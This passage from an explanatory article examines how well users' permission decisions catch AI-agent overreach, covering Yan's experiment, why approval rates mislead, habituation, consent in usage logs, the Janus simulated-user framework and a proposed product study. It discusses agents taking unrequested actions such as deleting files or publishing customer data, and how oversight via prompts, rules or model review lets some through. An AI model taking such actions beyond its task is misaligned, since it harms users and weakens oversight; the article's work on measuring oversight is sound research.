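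Sensitivity may also partly reflect participants refusing whatever sounded risky, without thinking about what the task needed. This strategy could work well because all seven overreach actions involved money, sending, deletion or private data, while five of the 11 required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, involved none of these.

The participants with model review faced a harder comparison because they decided on only three of the required actions, all of which involved deleting something or spending money. Yan's totals imply that they refused 15 of the 132 prompts about these actions. They blocked 53.9% of overreach, so their sensitivity was only about 1.3. Calculated from all 18 actions, it would be almost 2.0, because the eight actions that the model had already cleared would count as correct decisions by people. A team that wants to measure people's judgment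 should therefore count only the actions that people decided on.

### What an approval rate can't prove

Software can count approvals automatically, but the approval rate doesn't measure whether users approve the right actions. The best-known example is Anthropic's figure of 93% for Claude Code. Suppose users approve 930 of 1,000 prompts, and 50 of the 1,000 actions should have been refused. The 70 refusals could include all 50 of those actions or none of them.

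| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions refused | 50 | 0 |
| Bad actions approved | 0 | 50 |
| Good actions refused | 20 | 70 |
| Good actions approved | 930 | 880 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The 70 refusals may include all 50 bad actions, in which case the users blocked everything they should have and needlessly refused 20 other actions. But the refusals may also include none of the bad actions, and then the users would have been better off approving everything, since all 70 refusals were needless.

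An approval rate can prove that users approved bad actions, but only if the number of bad actions is known and exceeds the number of refusals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are bad and users approve 97% of the total. They refuse only 30, so they must have approved at least 20 bad ones. The click log doesn't record how many actions were bad, so someone has to determine that separately.

The log also doesn't record why someone approved, so a click made out of habit or haste looks the same as one made out of trust. This matters more when software learns from the clicks. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues that uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. The feedback could correct for some of the misleading clicks.

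### Where experiments can mislead

Overreach made up seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment, or 39%. Real work probably contains far less. If one action in 100 were overreach, and a user answered 1,000 prompts as Yan's participants did, she would refuse six of the ten overreaching actions and 58 of the 990 others. Only about 9% of her refusals would stop overreach, compared with 87% in the experiment.

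A user whose refusals are nearly always unnecessary will probably start to refuse less often. If she cut her rate of needless refusals from 5.9% to 1% while her sensitivity stayed the same, she would block only about 30% of overreach. Research on visual search has found a similar pattern, the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a target, such as a weapon in X-rayed luggage, more often when it is rare. A shift in their criterion seems to explain much of this effect. The comparison is limited because a luggage screener scans a picture, while an agent's user reads a command.

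This imaginary user would also approve about 94% of her prompts. Anthropic's 93% approval rate could therefore come equally well from people who judge as well as Yan's participants did or from people who don't read the prompts.

Short sessions miss habituation. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, whereas Anthropic's paid testers refused least often after 50 or more. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people granted too much when prompts overwhelmed them. An experiment that ends before the prompts become tedious will tend to make designs that rely on many prompts look better than they are.

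The simulated stakes may have made Yan's participants careless. But Yan also asked them to answer carefully and told them that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". These instructions may have made them more careful than people at work, where supervising the agent is usually a distraction from the real job. The experiment can't show which effect was stronger.

People can disagree about which actions count as overreach. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action, 30 allowed the phone call to the airport. If Yan had labelled the call as required rather than overreach, this group would have blocked 67.6% of overreach instead of 59.6%, and its sensitivity would have risen from about 1.8 to 2.0. The gap between designs would remain, because without the call the rule-setters blocked between 44% and 46% of overreach, more than 20 percentage points less than the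 group that approved each action.

Yan handles part of this problem by using two separate standards: whether the task called for an action, and whether the participant wanted the assistant to take that kind of action. Participants who approved every action followed their own earlier preferences in 75.2% of the cases Yan could match. Researchers can also ask people afterwards. At the end of Yan's study, participants saw the actions that had run and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". These answers help identify bad labels, but people may call an action fine because they have just approved it.

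### Usage logs, field studies and consent

In a field study, people supervise an agent on their own work for weeks or months. Researchers can observe whether users still read the hundredth permission prompt, whether they update old rules, and how they behave when their own files are at risk. Yan proposes longer deployments for similar reasons.

Usage logs can cover large numbers of people. They can record the permission mode, the rule that matched the request, the time between a prompt and its answer, and any later stop, undo or revocation. A rewind within a minute of an approval suggests that the user regretted approving. A two-second answer to a prompt about a long command suggests that the user didn't read the command, unless she had already seen it elsewhere.

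To find out what users intended, researchers can ask them about a small sample of their decisions immediately afterwards, as Bonné and colleagues did with Android permissions. The questions should be rare, and researchers should compare the behaviour of users who are asked with that of users who are not.

Logs of real work also raise questions of consent that Yan's simulation mostly avoided. The simulation involved no real accounts, and participants agreed beforehand to have their answers recorded without their names. It had no formal ethics review, because Yan had no access to an institutional review board. A project log can contain passwords, customers' names and unpublished code, and an email agent's log contains messages from people who never agreed to take part. An employer could also use the records to judge who works carelessly, which would give employees a reason to refuse to take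 part or to change their behaviour.

Accepting a product's terms of service is weak evidence that someone agreed to research on their permission decisions. A separate request that lists the data to be sent from their computer would be better. The software could send only the type of action, the user's answer and the time, but without the accompanying text nobody else can judge whether the agent overreached. As a compromise, users could label a few of their own past decisions on their computers and share only the labels. People who agree to this may differ from those who don't, so researchers should report how many declined.

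### Janus and simulated users

A simulated user can answer thousands of prompts without putting anyone's data at risk. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that uses simulated users to compare permission designs. One part, Janus-Core, is an agent that researchers can plug different designs into. The other, Janus-Harness, runs the tests automatically. According to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, the paper is due to appear at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2027.

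Brigham and colleagues tested six permission assistants that each involve the user in a different way. They ran the assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of synthetic responder (software that stands in for the user). Their criteria included privacy, security and how much mental effort each design requires.

One study found that user input can significantly strengthen privacy and security. For example, when someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, the agent can't tell whether the sender is a relative, but the user may know at once. The study also found that AI help with decisions can reduce the user's mental effort, and that a design has to allow for permission fatigue. No design was best in every situation. Yan reports that one assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and that a rule that suited the first case sometimes didn't fit a later one.

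The finding about mental effort needs the most caution. A synthetic responder doesn't get tired, so any measure of its effort is only a proxy, such as the number of questions it answers. If a simulation includes fatigue, the researchers have chosen the pattern it follows. The simulation can show that a design becomes unsafe if people tire quickly, but it can't measure how quickly they tire.

Using a language model to imitate users wouldn't necessarily solve this. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (2025), 94 people rated a model's responses to 90 sensitive scenarios for helpfulness and privacy protection. They often disagreed with one another about identical responses. Five language models that gave the same kind of ratings agreed closely with one another, but each model's ratings correlated poorly with the people's. Rating responses is different from answering permission prompts,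 but these results are still a good reason not to treat agreement among simulated users as evidence about real ones.

Simulated users can be useful for finding the limits of a design. In a simulation on Yan's data, one user approves every prompt and another always answers correctly. In the last row, the rules are the ones Yan's participants wrote.

| Design | Overreach blocked if the user always approves | If the user always answers correctly | With Yan's participants |
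|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 0% | 100% | 59.6% |
| Model review | 0% | 100% | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 13% | 94% | 39.6% |

The "never" rules give some protection even if the user stops reading, while the "allow" rules let some overreach through no matter how careful the user is. Yan's participants did worst with the rules, which only a study with people could have revealed. Based on the figures above alone, a designer might prefer the rules as the safer choice for inattentive people.

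### A minimal study for a product team

Suppose the company that makes the programmer's coding agent wants to compare two permission prompts for pushing code. The old one shows only the command, and the new one lists every change about to go out. A small team could run the comparison in five steps.

1. Recruit 80 people who use coding agents and randomly assign 40 to each prompt. Tell them that the study concerns working with an agent and that the researchers will explain some details only at the end.
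2. Give everyone a disposable copy of the same project and about an hour of work, with 30 scripted pushes at fixed points. Three of them go beyond the task, for example by publishing a file of customer data: one early, one in the middle and one late. Several of the required pushes should look just as sensitive, so that participants can't succeed by refusing whatever sounds risky.
3. Before the study, ask three people outside the team to label all 30 pushes, and replace any they disagree about.
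4. Near the end, let the agent delete a file without a prompt. Record whether the participant notices, which control she uses and whether the final project matches a correct copy.
5. Afterwards, give a short prediction test, ask which of the completed actions she didn't want, and explain the planted ones. Giving the test earlier would draw attention to the prompts.

The main measures are the share of overreach blocked and the share of required actions completed. The study also records the number of prompts, total time and recovery. Each group makes 120 decisions about overreach. If each person's decisions are moderately correlated with one another, the 95% interval for the difference between groups in the share of overreach blocked will be roughly plus or minus 16 percentage points, so the study can detect only a large improvement.

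The team should also decide beforehand how much of a drop in the share of required actions completed it will accept, for example five percentage points. Yan set no such margin, so couldn't claim that the three designs were equally good at getting the required work done.

Three bad pushes in 30 is still far more than most people see at work, so the study can suggest which prompt is better but can't predict how much overreach either will stop in daily use. If the new prompt does better, the team could offer it to volunteers for a month and, with their consent, record how long they take to answer each prompt and ask them about one decision a day. That would help show whether they keep reading the list of changes once they are used to it.
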